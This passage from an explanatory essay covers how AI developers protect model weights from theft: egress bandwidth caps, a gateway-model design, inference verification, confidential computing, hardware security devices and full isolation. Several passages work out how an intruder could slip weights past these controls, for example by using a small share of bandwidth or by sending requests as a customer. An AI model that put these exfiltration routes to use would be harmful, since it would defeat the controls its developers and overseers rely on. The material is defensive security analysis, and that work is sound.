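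The internal network needs protection too, because an intruder may copy the weights to a less protected machine before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests limiting transfers between a company's own systems, but acknowledges that the servers holding the weights may need fast links to the servers that combine text with images or sound and send the answers out.

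### What a cap means for a public service

RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful for preventing theft and had little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. The experts probably disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind, as a rough calculation shows.

RAND's SL4 cap for a 1 TB model is about 12,700 bits per second. A token, the unit in which models produce text, takes about four bytes, so the cap allows about 400 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per user, the model can answer eight people at once. That may be enough for a small research team that needs only summaries of its experiments, but it rules out running a public service from a single site.

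A service that answers a million people at once at the same speed needs 1.6 Gbit/s, enough to transfer the full file out in 83 minutes. Taking the whole connection would stop the service and alert its operators, but a thief could use only 1% of it and finish in six days. A cap set just above a large service's normal traffic therefore gives very little protection.

Developers can reduce the legitimate traffic by compressing it, because text compresses much better than weights do. If the answers shrank to a tenth of their size, the same million users would need 160 Mbit/s, and a thief taking 1% of that would need 58 days to copy the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest other savings for internal use, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave,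 and they say that a company needs other controls if they aren't.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a more drastic design. The most capable model stays behind a strict bandwidth limit and communicates only with a weaker "gateway" model, which asks it yes-or-no questions and writes the text that users receive. Each answer takes only one bit. The drawback is that users depend on the weaker model's writing and its ability to ask the right questions. The gateway's weights are also easier to steal because they sit behind a looser limit.

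Another measure is to check normal traffic for stolen data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving the server answer an incoming request, so that planted code could not send data at any other time. An intruder can get around this by signing up as a customer and sending requests, so the rule needs identity checks on customers and a monitor that examines the answers. The paper and Anthropic's own description of its safeguards both report that Anthropic uses egress limits, but neither shows what share of the weights could leave in a year.

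### Confidential computing

Customers' requests and answers still have to reach machines that run the model, and an administrator of an ordinary machine can read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights secret even from that administrator, because a chip must prove which software it is running before it receives them. The basic process has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it loads.
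2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The system that controls access to the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software.
4. If both are correct, that system sends the weights in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read.

With confidential computing, an intruder who took over the host computer would find only encrypted data, and a stolen session token, which was enough at Safe, would not help. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that AI developers should adopt confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production use.

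The proof shows which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If an attacker persuades the people with signing authority to approve a version that leaks the weights, the chip will correctly prove that it is running that version and will receive the weights. Bybit's wallet contract had the same limitation, since it could verify that a transaction had the required signatures but not that the transaction was harmless. The developer therefore has to protect the signing key and the list of approved software with the same approval rules it applies to copying the weights. It also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because every proof depends on the manufacturer's key.

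Developers can reduce how much of a system they have to trust. *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design described by Thiergart and colleagues, protects data on AI chips without relying on the computer's main processor to be trustworthy, which some commercial chips do. But features like this take years to design and cannot be added to finished chips, so developers have to negotiate with manufacturers early. A small developer may not buy enough chips to influence their design.

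RAND's proposed device for production models goes further. It is based on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. The device would hold the weights, and its hardware would permit only running the model and limited fine-tuning. No signature could authorise a copy, so it would matter less who was allowed to sign. Like a hardware wallet, the device would protect what it holds but could still carry out a harmful request. RAND acknowledges that limit and does not settle how to copy weights between devices when demand rises.

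### The dispute over full isolation

The main argument for full isolation is that weaker measures are unlikely to stop the strongest attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that standard products and practices could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A developer also cannot recover stolen weights, so it has good reason to prevent a theft even if doing so is expensive.

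Thiergart and colleagues expect that once a company's models do most of its AI research, the company will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could then isolate that model without giving up its main source of value. Less sensitive models could stay outside the isolated environment. The argument is weaker for a company that depends on customers' payments to finance its research.

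Thiergart (2025), who supports SL5, raised some of the strongest doubts in *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared. She listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at all at this level. She expected few leading engineers to agree to move to a remote desert site to work beside the machines. She also said that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that the strict separation of information usual in government programmes would reduce productivity too much.

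The later draft addresses some of these objections. It extends the isolated network to offices in cities such as San Francisco, so engineers would not have to move, and replaces government clearances with private vetting. Both changes weaken the protection. Each office has to meet the same building standards, and encrypted links between sites carry traffic across land the company doesn't control. Thiergart and colleagues say it is uncertain whether those links, or private vetting, would protect well enough against a hostile state.

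Isolation also makes it harder to train one model across several data centres, which normally exchange updates continually over fast links. Each enclave must be in a single facility with no direct network connection to another enclave, and any transfer above the egress limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may prove infeasible, and speculate that couriers could instead carry the updates between sites once a day.

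Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues would put a public chatbot behind a complete air gap, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. RAND would isolate training and the research that needs direct access to weights, and would move production models into its special devices. The network in the SL5 draft has no publicly accessible part. Isolation is therefore a reasonable aim for models in training and for those a company uses only internally. A company that offers a model to the public has to rely on confidential computing, a narrow interface and whatever egress limit the traffic allows, at least until something like RAND's device exists.

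This division still leaves a commercial problem, because a company earns most from its newest model while competitors have nothing as good, and that is also when the weights are most valuable to a thief. Managers under pressure to release the model may choose a partial measure and call it isolation. Outsiders could check that claim if the company published its egress cap relative to the size of the weights and listed what was allowed to cross the boundary.

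### Costs and dates

Thiergart and colleagues give no building cost for an SL5 facility. RAND's figures are for staff, and it expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4, compared with at least two dozen at SL3. It also says that some SL5 measures may take years to put in place.

In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force wanted US companies to have the option of SL5 within three years. The task force's March 2026 draft gives the date as 2028 or 2029 and says a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart estimated informally in 2025 that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and she thought the effort had probably started about three years late. Official guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations,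 was still an initial public draft in July 2026.

The six-month switch is possible only if the shielded buildings and suitable chips already exist. A company that wants the option by 2029 has to order them years earlier, before it knows whether it will need them. It can put an egress cap on the research machines that hold the weights much sooner, because the cap requires no new building or new kind of chip.
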